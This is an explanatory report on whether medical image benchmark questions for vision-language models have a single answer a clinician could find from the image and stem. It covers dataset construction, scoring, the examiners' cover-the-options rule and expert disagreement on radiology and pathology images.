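# Whether medical image questions have one answer a clinician can find, and what this means for testing vision-language models

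## What is a medical image question, and what is its score taken to show?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers test such models on medicine largely through visual question answering (VQA). The model receives a medical image, such as a chest radiograph or a picture of stained tissue, and a written question about it. A program then compares the model's answer with one fixed in advance. A collection of such questions with agreed scoring rules is called a benchmark. The score is usually a single number, the percentage of correct answers.

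*PMC-VQA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical question. The image is a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of a brain, with arrows pointing at bright patches deep in both halves. The question text, or stem, is "What is the name of the medical imaging technique used in this case?" The four options are X-ray, magnetic resonance imaging, computed tomography (CT) and ultrasound. The answer that the benchmark counts as correct, called the answer key, is magnetic resonance imaging, and the three wrong options are called distractors. The image, stem, options and key make up one item. The image comes from a journal article, where its caption attributes the bright patches to mineral deposits, but the benchmark does not give the caption to the model under test.

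A radiologist could answer this item with the options covered. The rest of this report concerns this covered-options criterion, which is that a competent clinician should be able to determine a single correct answer from the image and the stem alone. The item is also very easy, because answering it requires recognizing only the kind of machine that made the picture, not the mineral deposits that made the case worth publishing.

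### Formats, scoring and chance

The same picture could be paired with a yes/no question ("Is this an MRI?") or an open-ended one with no answer options. The format determines what a score of, say, 50% means.

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest to score. The model outputs a letter, and a program checks it against the key. Chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four options and 20% with five. A model can beat chance without using the image or the question if the correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters. In PMC-VQA the correct option is B in 30.87% of items and D in 15.97%, so a model that always picks B scores about 31%.

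Random guessing also raises scores that are well above chance level. If a model can answer a fraction *p* of the items without guessing and picks at random among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. A score of 60% on four-option items therefore corresponds to answering about 47% of them without guessing. This estimate is rough, because a model that can rule out two distractors does better than random guessing.

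On yes/no questions, random guessing scores 50% on average, and giving the same answer every time scores the share of questions with that answer. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, calculated the scores for constant answers on the closed questions in the test set of VQA-RAD, an early radiology dataset. Always answering "yes" scored 42.8%, and always answering "no" scored 48.9%. (These add up to less than 100% because some closed questions offer a different choice, such as left or right.) Models trained only on other data did no better than these constant answers. The best model trained on VQA-RAD scored 60.6%, only 11.7 percentage points above always answering "no".

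Random guessing scores almost nothing on open-ended items with many possible answers, though a model that has learned which answers are common will still gain some points. Open-ended answers are harder to score, however. If a question asks which lobe a lesion is in, the key is "right upper lobe" and the model answers "right lung", exact matching gives no credit. Token F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer, gives 0.4. Lau and colleagues, marking by hand, gave half a point. They gave "right lung" full marks when the question was only "where is the lesion?", because that wording does not say how precise the answer should be.

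Automatic measures can be badly misleading. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, grades an answer by how much wording it shares with the reference answer, and on the closed VQA-RAD questions it ranked the constant reply "no" above every trained model. Even sensible measures can differ considerably. An individual developer's 2026 model card for *VaidenceVLM 1.0* reports three scores on the English test questions of SLAKE, another radiology dataset: 57% by exact match, 62% by token F1, and 81% by exact match on the yes/no questions alone. A table could list any of the three as the model's SLAKE score.

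### Where the items come from

Fifteen volunteer clinical trainees wrote the questions in VQA-RAD. They looked at images from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases, and wrote questions as if they were asking a colleague. Lau and colleagues told them that each question had to be answerable from the image alone and should have only one correct answer, which comes close to the covered-options criterion. The dataset has 315 images and 3,515 question-answer pairs. Of these, 1,515 are original questions and the rest are rewordings.

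Giving the trainees an instruction does not show that they managed to follow it. A second trainee reworded and answered a colleague's questions, and the two agreed fairly well. But a quarter of the original and freely reworded questions did not get a usable second reading, and these stayed in the dataset, where they could end up in the test set. The trainees also had caption information to make up for their limited experience. Their agreement is therefore decent evidence that the answers fit the captioned cases, but weaker evidence that someone with only the image could have found them.

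*PATHVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used software instead of question writers to turn the captions of 4,998 images, taken from two pathology textbooks and an online teaching library, into 32,799 question-answer pairs. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, breaks each caption into short statements, and fixed rules turn the statements into questions. If a caption states that microscopy shows coagulative necrosis (a form of tissue death) of the bowel wall, the question is whether microscopy shows it, and the key is "yes". For items with the key "no", the software replaces part of the statement with a phrase of the same grammatical type from another caption. For open-ended items, it deletes part of the statement and turns the rest into a question whose key is the missing part.

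Every step of this procedure works on grammar. He and colleagues then describe people proofreading the questions for spelling, syntax and inconsistent meaning, and removing those that were too short or vague. They do not describe a pathologist comparing the questions with the images. A swapped-in phrase might therefore be true of the image too, which would make the answer "no" wrong. A question could also depend on a fact in the caption that no image could show. In one of the paper's examples, the statement that most scars are gone after a year of abstinence becomes the question "When are most scars gone?", which no one could answer from a microscope image.

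PMC-VQA used a language model instead of grammar rules to write its questions. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the captions of figures in medical journal articles, but not the figures themselves, and asked for five four-option questions on each, answerable from the caption. Two automatic filters reduced the resulting 1.5 million or so items to about 227,000, on 149,000 images. The first removed items that a text-only model could answer. The second was a classifier meant to remove items that depend on caption information missing from the image, such as the number of patients in a study group. The classifier was right about 82% of the time on held-out examples, so a fair number of unanswerable items must have remained. The team checked only a test set of 2,000 items by hand.

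The filters also could not catch a wrong answer key, and one of the paper's sample items has one. The question asks which arteries appear in the top and bottom rows of a set of heart scans. According to the caption, the top row shows the left circumflex artery and the bottom row shows the right coronary artery. None of the four options gives that pair in that order, and the key pairs the right coronary artery with the left anterior descending artery instead.

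The largest of these datasets is ReXVQA, with 694,841 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Pal, Lee and colleagues (*ReXVQA*) started from radiologists' reports, which have an advantage over textbook captions because a radiologist wrote each one about that patient's images during ordinary care. The language model GPT-4o broke the reports into single findings and turned these into questions. A board-certified radiologist reviewed 520 questions while the team was developing the method, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the final number.

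But a report includes only what one radiologist thought worth writing down, and it leaves out most of what is normal. In a question about which finding is absent, several of the options may be absent, which gives the question more than one correct answer. The reviewing radiologist found this to be the most common fault, and the team revised its instructions to the language model and added checks against the reports. Questions about absent findings make up more than a third of the dataset, so its quality depends heavily on how well those revisions worked on items that no radiologist has read.

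### Which benchmarks developers report in 2026

VQA-RAD, PathVQA and PMC-VQA were released between 2018 and 2023, and the models their builders first tested on them are long obsolete. One of those models, trained on everyday photographs, answered many open-ended radiology questions with "face", "clock" or "banana". Developers still test new models on some of the datasets. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's developers removed PathVQA from the training data of MedGemma, their open medical model, because of possible problems with the dataset's quality. They still use VQA-RAD and SLAKE to measure the model. The 2026 model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, lists SLAKE and PMC-VQA under the heading "Medical VQA".

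The newer benchmark that these developers share is *MedXpertQA* (2025), a set of expert-level exam questions from 17 medical specialties. Its image part includes patient records and examination results along with the pictures, and *MedXpertQA* contrasts this with older datasets of simple questions made from image captions. It is the only medical image test in *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the notes Meta published with the scores of its 2026 model Muse Spark. Those notes describe 2,000 items with five options each. The model answers in free text, and a second language model extracts the letter of the chosen option.

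With five options, random guessing would score 20% on average, and the published scores start not far above that. Sellergren and colleagues report 24.4% for the smaller version of MedGemma and 67.5% for OpenAI's o3, now an old model. By the formula above, these scores correspond to answering about 5% and 59% of the questions without guessing. The highest score in the Qwen table is 67.3%.

Sellergren and colleagues caution that benchmark results, including their own, are only a first step towards showing that a model is useful in practice. Research groups score the same VQA benchmark in different ways, which makes results hard to compare across papers. The older benchmarks have also been public for years, so scores on them may have risen partly because test questions leaked into training data.

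### From the score to the ability

Readers of a score table take a high score to mean that the model can interpret medical images, and some papers say so outright. Pal and colleagues compared models with three senior radiology residents on 200 randomly chosen cases. MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best resident 77.27%, a difference of about 13 questions. The paper calls this a milestone at which AI performance exceeds human evaluation on chest X-ray interpretation.

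Drawing that conclusion from the percentage assumes that each item has a correct answer and that the image supports it. The three residents scored between 66% and 77%. Some of their misses were surely misreadings, but others may have been sound readings that disagreed with an answer key GPT-4o had derived from a report. The percentages do not separate the two. A model that has learned the patterns in such keys can outscore the residents on this test without reading X-rays any better than they do.

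One also has to assume that the model used the image to reach its answer. An item may contain a textual shortcut, which is a cue in the stem, the options or the regularities of the dataset that gives away the answer without the image. This is a practical concern for ReXVQA, and other researchers have trained a model on its text alone to see how well it could answer without the images.

Where either assumption fails, the item loses validity, because a right or wrong answer no longer reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The two failures can push scores in opposite directions. Suppose a test has 100 four-option items, ten of which have two defensible answers but only one marked correct. A radiologist who reads every image perfectly and picks at random between the two answers in those ten will score about 95. A model that ignores the images, finds the marked answer from the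 wording in 40 items and guesses on the other 60 will score about 55, more than twice the chance level.

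## What does it mean for a question to have one answer with the options covered?

The covered-options criterion comes from medical examining. Case and Swanson (2002) call it the "cover-the-options" rule in *Constructing Written Test Questions For the Basic and Clinical Sciences*, the revised third edition of a manual for exam question writers. The manual is published by the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps produce the US medical licensing examinations. A good item has the whole question in its stem, so an examiner could drop the options and have candidates write their answers in. NBME's *Test-Item Writing*, a one-page extract from the manual, tells writers to cover the options, check whether candidates could answer from the stem alone, and rewrite the item if they could not.

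Case and Swanson's example of a question that fails is "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" Pseudogout is a disease in which calcium crystals inflame the joints. With the options covered, candidates have almost nothing to answer. The options include that the disease occurs frequently in women, that it seldom involves acute joint pain, and that it responds well to the drug allopurinol. To pick the best one, candidates have to decide whether a statement about women is more or less true than a statement about pain.

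Knowledgeable candidates can lose the mark on a stem like this because they have to guess what the writer had in mind. Candidates who know very little can also get the mark. If the stem contains no specific question, the content has to go into the options, and long options tend to contain clues. For example, a statement with "never" in it is probably false. Case and Swanson note that such clues are common in items that break the rule. *Quality determination of assessment items*, a guide from the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), treats an assessment as invalid if someone who has the knowledge answers incorrectly or someone who lacks it answers correctly.

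The rule has spread well beyond the NBME. Susan Case later worked on the US bar examination, and Case (2020), in *Multiple Choice Drafting Guidelines*, gives the people who write law questions the same instruction. Radiologists call it the "cover test". In American Board of Radiology's *Writing Items for the ABR* (2025), a set of training slides, the stem includes any images, so a writer who applies the test covers the options and leaves the image visible. The slides recommend "What type of artifact is shown?" over "Which of the following statements about the image is true?" (An artifact is a false feature that the imaging process creates.)

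### A loose version and a strict version

Examiners do not always mean the same thing by the cover test. The American Board of Radiology's *Item Writers' Guide* (2018) describes it in one place as being able to predict "the type of answer being sought" and in another as being able to formulate the answer itself. The 2023 edition keeps this loose wording, while the 2025 slides refer only to predicting the answer.

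The difference between the loose and strict versions matters for image questions. "What is the most likely diagnosis?" meets the loose version with any picture, even a blank film, because the reader can tell that the answer should be a diagnosis. Whether it meets the strict version depends on what the image shows.

The NBME has softened the strict version. The sixth edition of the *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) says that a test-taker should "usually" be able to "guess" the correct answer without seeing the options. That is reasonable advice for item writers, because colleagues and review committees still have to approve their items. But counting how many items in a finished benchmark fail requires a definition that gives a yes or no for each item.

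### A definition for image questions

Let *x* be the image and *q* the stem. Let *A*(*x*, *q*) be the set of clinically distinct answers that competent clinicians would accept, given only *x* and *q*. An item with answer key *k* meets the covered-options criterion if

*A*(*x*, *q*) = {*k*},

which means that the set has exactly one member and the key matches it.

"Clinically distinct" keeps differences of wording from counting as differences of opinion. "Enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" count as one answer. "Right lung" and "right upper lobe" also count as one answer if the stem asks only where a lesion is and the lesion is in that lobe. "Right upper lobe" and "right lower lobe" count as two answers.

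"Would accept" is broader than "would say first". A radiologist may write down one diagnosis and agree that a colleague's different diagnosis fits the image just as well. Both diagnoses then belong to *A*. A tired radiologist's misreading does not, because the radiologist would withdraw it on a second look. No one can observe *A* directly, so a panel of clinicians can only estimate it.

An item can fail the criterion in three ways:

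- **No answer.** The set is empty, because the image and stem do not contain enough information, as with the PathVQA question "When are most scars gone?"
- **Several answers.** The set has two or more members, and the key gives credit for only one of them.
- **Wrong key.** The set has one member, but the key is something else, as in the PMC-VQA item about heart arteries.

If the answer key is wrong, even a clinician who reads every image perfectly will always lose the mark. With the other two faults, whether they get the mark depends partly on chance.

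Exam boards can often detect wrong answer keys and items with two correct answers from candidates' responses. Billings and colleagues show an item on which only 2% of test-takers chose the keyed option and 76% chose another, a pattern typical of a wrong key. On another item, 40% of the top-scoring quarter chose the keyed option and 43% chose one other option, which suggests two correct answers. These patterns appear only when many people answer the same item, so the three residents who took the ReXVQA test are far too few to reveal them.

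The definition also explains why questions about absent findings cause trouble. In its 2025 slides, the American Board of Radiology states that negative phrasing fails the cover test and allows it only in special cases, such as asking which drug a patient should not receive. A chest X-ray lacks hundreds of possible findings, so if the question is which finding is absent, *A* has hundreds of members. ReXVQA items with this question fail the criterion even if only one of their four options is absent from the image.

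### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question always passes the loose version of the cover test, because the stem implies "yes" and "no" even when those words are covered, but it can still fail the definition.

The question "Is there a pneumothorax?" asks whether air has collected between the lung and the chest wall. On a clear film, *A* is {yes} or {no}, and the item passes if the key agrees. If a faint line could be either the edge of the lung or a fold of skin, competent readers may defend both answers, and *A* is {yes, no}. For "Does the patient have a fever?", *A* is empty, because a radiograph does not show temperature. The wrong-key fault can also occur when a phrase that PathVQA's software swapped in to make a "no" item happens to fit the image, so *A* is {yes} but the key is "no".

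Many yes/no questions also have an unstated threshold. Two radiologists can agree on how much fluid is around a lung and still answer "Is the effusion large?" differently. Case and Swanson make this objection to true/false items in general. Test-takers have to decide how true a statement must be before they call it true, and that decision may have nothing to do with clinical knowledge. Reviewers at the NBME rewrote or discarded true/false items far more often than items in other formats, and the NBME eventually stopped using them. The American Board of Radiology also lists yes/no among the option types to avoid.

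Benchmark developers still use yes/no questions, which are easy to score and allow comparison with older datasets. For *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists wrote questions about 157 cases, including a yes/no question for each. The paper lists comparison with PathVQA as one benefit of the yes/no questions.

### Needing the image is a separate condition

An item can meet the covered-options criterion even if someone can answer it without looking at the image. It meets a separate condition, image necessity, if no one can answer it reliably without the image.

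Lewis (2011), in *'Bare bones' multiple choice question item writing guide*, a two-page guide for radiology teachers, includes both conditions. For questions without images, Lewis asks whether a knowledgeable candidate could answer without the options. For questions with images, the check is whether a candidate with good test-taking skills could answer without the images, which should not be possible. In Lewis's example of a bad item, candidates choose the best description of the findings on an ultrasound scan. "Large kidney stone" and "heterogeneous mass" each appear in three of the five options, so a shrewd candidate picks one that combines them. A radiologist might well be able to describe that scan correctly with the options covered, and the item would then meet the covered-options criterion even though candidates could answer it without the image.

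The covered-options criterion depends on the image, the stem and the key, but not on the distractors. Whether the image is needed depends on the stem and the options, because someone without the image can still use both. Changing only the distractors can therefore make the image unnecessary without affecting whether the question has one correct answer.

One radiograph can illustrate all four combinations. Suppose it is a frontal chest X-ray of a standing adult with a pneumothorax on the right. The edge of the lung is visible as a thin white line, with no lung markings beyond it. The gap between the lung and the chest wall is 3.5 cm at the top of the lung but only 1 cm at the level of the hilum, where the main airway and blood vessels enter the lung. Nothing else is abnormal.

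| | Meets the covered-options criterion | Fails the covered-options criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs the image** | "What is the main abnormality on this radiograph?" | "Is this pneumothorax large?" |
| **Does not need the image** | "This radiograph shows air between the right lung and the chest wall. What is the diagnosis?" | "Which of the following statements about pneumothorax is true?" |

Asked "What is the main abnormality on this radiograph?", a radiologist looking at the image would answer "right-sided pneumothorax", and no competent colleague would defend a different answer. Someone who had only the text of the question could name dozens of abnormalities that appear on chest X-rays and would have no good reason to choose this one.

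*"This radiograph shows air between the right lung and the chest wall. What is the diagnosis?"* This question also has only one acceptable answer, but the stem describes the finding. A medical student could answer by recalling the definition of pneumothorax, so a correct answer is evidence of vocabulary but not of the ability to read an X-ray.

The question "Is this pneumothorax large?" fails if the same image supports two defensible answers. Under one widely used American convention, doctors measure the gap at the top of the lung and call 3 cm or more large. Under a British convention, they measure level with the hilum and use a threshold of 2 cm. The answer for one image can therefore be yes under the American convention and no under the British one. The question still requires the image, because doctors need it to take either measurement.

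The question "Which of the following statements about pneumothorax is true?" has the same problem as the pseudogout question. With the options covered, many true statements could answer it. If the options were "It can recur", "It affects only smokers", "It always requires surgery" and "It never causes pain", general knowledge would be enough to pick the right one without looking at the X-ray.

So meeting one condition does not imply meeting the other, and a developer has to check both. Trying to meet one can even make the other harder to meet. A hazy patch on a chest X-ray might be infection, bleeding or a tumor. Adding several days of fever and cough to the stem makes infection the best answer, but it also lets someone without the X-ray guess infection. *OpenMedReason* (2026), a project in which a language model writes exam-style questions from medical images and their accompanying text,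 instructs the model to reject a case if a fair stem would have to reveal the diagnosis or the visual finding. It also lists "No single best answer" and "Image not necessary" as separate grounds for rejection.

*MedGEN-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that produce both text and images, similarly instructs clinical experts to judge separately whether a question is unambiguous and whether it requires visual interpretation.

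Other quality ratings can resemble a check of the covered-options criterion without being one. Naeem and colleagues had pathologists rate the correct multiple-choice options in PathOPEN as if they were answers to open-ended questions, which is close to Case and Swanson's idea of a write-in question. But the pathologists saw each answer and judged whether it addressed the question and used the image. They could give it full marks without considering whether a different answer would also deserve them.

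For another PathOPEN rating, two vision-language models, with no pathologists involved, judged whether the correct option is a complete clinical statement on its own. A bare label that makes sense only next to the other options scores zero. This rating helps find options that depend on the rest of the list, but it doesn't measure whether the question has one answer with the options covered. "Pneumothorax" is a bare label but a good answer to "What is the diagnosis?", while a long, complete sentence can describe just one of three equally plausible diagnoses.

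### Is "best of those listed" good enough?

The main objection to the criterion is that multiple-choice questions were never meant to work without their options. Medical exams usually use one-best-answer items, in which candidates choose the best of the listed options. NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the US, advises question writers in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2022) to include the words "of the following" so that the question relates clearly to the options. On this view, the options are part of the question, and covering them changes what the candidate has to do.

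The NBME's own model items support part of this. One describes a man with four days of worsening weakness and no reflexes, ten days after a respiratory infection, and asks which of five diagnoses is most likely. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Billings and colleagues point out that the other four diagnoses are not completely wrong. Experts would call them somewhat likely, but less likely than Guillain-Barré.

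A question can still meet the covered-options criterion when some distractors are partly right. The question here is which diagnosis is *most likely*, and a neurologist would write "Guillain-Barré syndrome" without seeing the list. Removing the phrase "of the following" would not change the answer.

Covering the options does matter for another of Case and Swanson's examples, which asks which city is closest to New York City and offers Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles and "none of the above". They use it to show the trouble with "none of the above", because a student who picks that option may be thinking of Philadelphia or of London. Without that option, Boston is clearly the best answer listed, but no one who knows the map would write "Boston" with the options covered, because Philadelphia is much closer. The four-city item therefore fails the covered-options criterion, although it is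 fair as a comparison of those cities.

The exam format requires only that one option be better than the others on the list. Covering the options tests whether the question meets a stricter standard, that the same answer would still be correct if the writer had chosen different distractors.

#### When the options only set the level of detail

Relying on the options is sometimes harmless under either standard. The 2018 guide from the American Board of Radiology distinguishes questions with unlimited possible answers, such as a diagnosis, from questions with a small fixed set, such as which chamber of the heart contains an abnormality. A radiologist knows the four chambers without seeing them listed, so the options add no information.

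Options can also show how precise the answer should be. If the stem is "Where is the lesion?" and the options are the lobes of the lungs, a radiologist who would have written "right lung" learns that the question is about lobes, but still has to find the lobe on the image. This is legitimate as long as the image shows that much detail. If the film clearly shows that the lesion is in the right lung but not which lobe it is in, the item has no answer as precise as the key requires.

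Distractors can also make an item easier or harder without changing its answer. Both radiology guides use the capital of Arizona as an example. Phoenix is easy to pick from a list with Albuquerque, Dallas and Sacramento, and harder to pick from a list of four Arizona cities. An item can therefore meet the covered-options criterion and still be trivially easy because of its distractors.

To check whether the options only set the level of detail, a clinician can write down an answer before seeing them. They do only that if exactly one option gives the same answer, perhaps in more or less detail, and the image supports that detail. If the clinician has to drop a good answer because it is not listed, part of the final answer came from the options.

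#### When the options supply the answer

The item that Billings and colleagues use to illustrate the cover-the-options rule arguably fails this check. A 58-year-old man has a swollen knee, and the stem gives the crystal and X-ray findings of pseudogout. The question asks for the most appropriate drug treatment from a list, and the keyed answer is ibuprofen. With the options covered, a doctor could reasonably write "colchicine" or "a steroid injection into the joint", both of which are standard treatments. Colchicine is not on the list, but betamethasone, a steroid that doctors inject into joints, is included as a distractor. The findings point to one diagnosis but allow more than one treatment, and ibuprofen is the best choice mostly because of which other options are listed.

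A licensing board may find that acceptable, because it wants to know whether a candidate can recognize a suitable drug among less suitable ones. It is a more serious problem for a benchmark of image interpretation. Suppose the question about the chest X-ray above is "What caused this pneumothorax?" The film alone cannot distinguish a burst air blister on the surface of the lung from a recent needle procedure. But if the options are a burst air blister, high blood pressure, gallstones and a vitamin deficiency, the blister is clearly the best choice, and a model can pick it using only the list and some general medical knowledge, without the X-ray.

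Leaving out "of the following" does not fix a question that depends on its options. The pathologists who wrote PathOPEN's multiple-choice stems avoided the phrase so that other researchers could reuse the items as open-ended questions. That works if the stem and image already determine the answer. If they don't, removing the phrase only hides the question's dependence on its options. For example, if the key to "What city is closest to New York City?" is "Boston", the key is wrong, and a scoring program that uses it will mark "Philadelphia" as an error even though Philadelphia is closer.

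## Why might a competent clinician find no single answer?

Some questions, like the one about the cause of a pneumothorax, ask for something the image does not show. Often the missing information is in the patient's notes, on the next slice of the scan or visible under a different stain, but the test item leaves it out. Experts also disagree about some images even when they have all the information they would normally want.

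### Missing history and earlier scans

Consolidation is a white area on a chest X-ray where something has replaced the air in the lung. The substance can be pus from an infection, fluid from a failing heart, or blood, and these can look alike. Radiologists normally use the patient's history to tell them apart.

For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists in Cambridge read 650 chest X-rays without notes or reports. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements and attributed many of them to the missing patient history. Without it, one reader might commit to "consolidation" while the other chose only "lung opacity", a broad term for any abnormally white area. "What is the diagnosis?" can have several defensible answers for such an X-ray, even if everyone agrees where the white area is.

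Questions about whether a condition has changed need an earlier scan for comparison. In one sample item in *OpenMedReason*, a patient has taken amoxicillin for ten months for an inflammatory condition in the abdomen and has a repeat CT scan to check the response. The question is which drug treatment is now most appropriate, but the stem does not describe the first scan. If the repeat scan is clear, a clinician can reasonably stop the antibiotic. If some inflammation remains, the clinician needs the first scan to tell whether it is shrinking, which favors continuing, or growing, which favors a different drug.

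### One slice or one patch

A CT or MRI study is a stack of slices, often hundreds, but a benchmark item may include only one. A small white dot in the lung on one CT slice could be a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on. A radiologist would scroll through the adjacent slices, where a vessel continues and a nodule soon disappears. *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (Mishra, Silpasuwanchai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 studies of medical VQA and found no model that accepted several views of the same patient. Newer models accept several images, but that doesn't help if the dataset kept only one.

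Pathologists have the same trouble with magnification. They move between a low-power view, which shows how the tissue is organized, and a high-power view, which shows individual cells. The usual input size in the studies that Mishra and colleagues reviewed was a patch of 224 by 224 pixels. At 0.25 micrometers per pixel, a common scanning resolution, that patch is 56 micrometers wide, only a few cells across. A melanoma is invasive if its cells have spread from the outer layer of the skin into the layer below. A patch that small may show that the cells look abnormal but not which layer they are in.

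The patch can also come from a part of the tumor that doesn't show the diagnosis. Carcinoma ex pleomorphic adenoma is a cancer that grows out of a benign salivary gland tumor. If the answer key gives the diagnosis for the whole tumor but the patch comes from the benign part, a pathologist who reads the patch correctly will be marked wrong.

The diagnosis can also depend on the stain. Most microscope images in benchmarks use hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which color cell nuclei blue and most other material pink. If the shapes are inconclusive, pathologists order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to color a particular protein. Burghout, Weijer and colleagues (2026), in *The SALV-Dataset Registry*, reviewed 685 salivary gland tumors in this way. They changed one diagnosis from pleomorphic adenoma to basal cell adenoma after staining showed the protein beta-catenin in the tumor's nuclei,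 and another from a cancer to a benign tumor after a genetic test found an *IDH2* mutation. If a benchmark item pairs the H&E image of either tumor with "What is the diagnosis?", the correct answer depends on a test result the reader cannot see.

### Look-alikes and unclear levels of detail

Some diseases look alike on the image provided. In the salivary gland study, pathologists often disagreed over whether a tumor was an adenoid cystic carcinoma, a polymorphous adenocarcinoma or a basal cell adenocarcinoma. All three are cancers, so the question "Is this tumor benign or malignant?" could have one answer even when pathologists disagree about the type.

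They also disagreed over where to draw the line between diagnoses. A pleomorphic adenoma can consist mostly of myoepithelial cells, and a tumor made entirely of such cells is a myoepithelioma. Both are benign, and two pathologists can describe the same cells in the same words and still choose different names. A question that specifies "benign or malignant", "tumor type" or "subtype" makes clear how precise the answer should be, but it doesn't settle a disputed boundary between subtypes. An answer key can also go out of date. Burghout and colleagues revised some diagnoses because the World Health Organization had since recognized new tumor types.

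### Questions written from a report

The radiologist who wrote a report usually knew why the patient came in and may have had earlier scans to compare. Someone who writes questions from the report relies on conclusions based on this information.

In a study by Fytas and colleagues, the two radiologists who had read the X-rays also labeled the written reports without seeing the images. Across 12 types of finding, the reports contained 618 positive findings, and 245 of these (40%) were negative in the final reading of the image alone. This mismatch was more common for consolidation, where 93 of 148 positive reports (63%) had no matching positive on the image. The radiologists also saw 794 findings on the images, of which 469 (59%) were negative according to the report.

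These numbers do not show who was right. The reporting radiologist may have used the history well or been biased by it, and may have left out minor findings on purpose. But if the question is "Is there consolidation?" and the answer key comes from the report, a competent reader of the image will often disagree with the key.

### A published list of reasons to reject a question

The question-writing model in *OpenMedReason* sees an image with its caption and related passages from a journal article, and must reject the case if any of ten conditions holds. Four of them bear directly on whether the question has one answer and needs the image:

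| Ground for rejection | A question it should remove |
|---|---|
| No single best answer | "What is the diagnosis?" for a white area that could be infection, fluid or blood |
| Missing required information | "How long has the patient had this tumor?" |
| Unseen visual dependency (another panel, view or date) | "Has this nodule grown?" with one scan |
| Image not necessary | "Which type of scan uses a strong magnet?" |

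Most of the remaining conditions concern whether the article supports the question and whether the stem gives the answer away.

The biggest gap is in the second row. Information counts as missing only if it is absent from both the image and the article text, but the clinician or model taking the test never sees the article. If the caption reports that a biopsy showed lymphoma, the model writing the question can treat the diagnosis as available and write a question that no one could answer from the image and stem. A later check has the same weakness because the language model that performs it also reads the article text. This check can catch an answer key that contradicts the caption, but it is poorly suited to detecting when the caption contains information that the image doesn't show.

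The list also has no separate entry for an unclear level of detail, the wrong magnification or a missing stain, although the dataset includes microscope images. A model could reject such cases as ambiguous, but only if it detected the problem. The amoxicillin question became a sample item even though its answer may depend on a scan from another date. In another sample item, the only imaging mentioned is a year-old MRI scan, and the question is which symptom the patient is likely to have now.

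### How often do experts disagree?

Studies of reader agreement usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each reader calls 10% of films positive. They would agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

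In the Cambridge study, kappa between the two radiologists was 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but only 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). When the same two radiologists labeled written reports, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94. They could apply the labels consistently, so most of the disagreement must have come from reading the images.

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, collected readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. On 22,712 chest X-rays with at least two readings, agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.30 for pneumonia. It was lowest, at 0.23, for "pleural other", a catch-all for thickening, scarring and similar changes in the lining of the lung. Readers tended to name the specific change instead. Fractures were also rare in these films, but their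 kappa was 0.70. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unclear labels caused more disagreement than rarity did.

For atelectasis, the *CheXthought* readers' kappa was 0.69, far above the 0.15 in Cambridge. The studies used different patients and methods. The *CheXthought* readers had clinical context for about four in five images and described aloud what they saw, while the Cambridge readers had no context and marked every finding as positive, uncertain or negative. A kappa for "atelectasis" therefore depends partly on how researchers ask the question. But disagreement remains common with more readers. *CheXpert*, a public chest X-ray collection, has a 500-image test set that five radiologists labeled independently. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five saw atelectasis in 32 images and all five ruled it out in 200. They disagreed on the other 268.

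In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight specialist pathologists classified 792 skin lesions from eight German hospitals as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, nevus (a mole) or something else. Dermatologists had removed each lesion because it might be melanoma. All eight pathologists agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 lesions with a final diagnosis of non-invasive melanoma.

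These cases were harder than average, but the pathologists had more information than most benchmarks provide. They could zoom in anywhere on the slide and knew the patient's age, sex and history of melanoma, and the lesion's location on the body. They did not have immunohistochemistry.

Some disagreements are careless errors, but such errors are unlikely to explain the disagreements about most of the non-invasive melanomas, where specialists with a median of 34 years' experience repeatedly disagreed.

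### What a key from one reader is worth

The melanoma panel disagreed with the hospital's pathologist on 118 of the 792 lesions (14.9%). A model that matched the panel on every lesion would therefore score 85% against a key taken from the hospital diagnoses. In 11 of the 118, all eight panelists independently gave the same diagnosis, which would normally suggest that the key was wrong. But some hospital pathologists had extra stains, so the panel was not necessarily right.

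Individual readers also have different thresholds for making a diagnosis. Across the panel, the share of lesions that each reader called invasive melanoma ranged from 18.8% to 28.9%. If a benchmark's answer key comes from one reader, it partly measures how closely a model matches that reader's threshold.

The choice of answer key can change which model appears best. Fytas and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on chest X-rays and ranked them twice, first against the image readings and then against the reports. For atelectasis, the two rankings were only weakly correlated (about 0.21).

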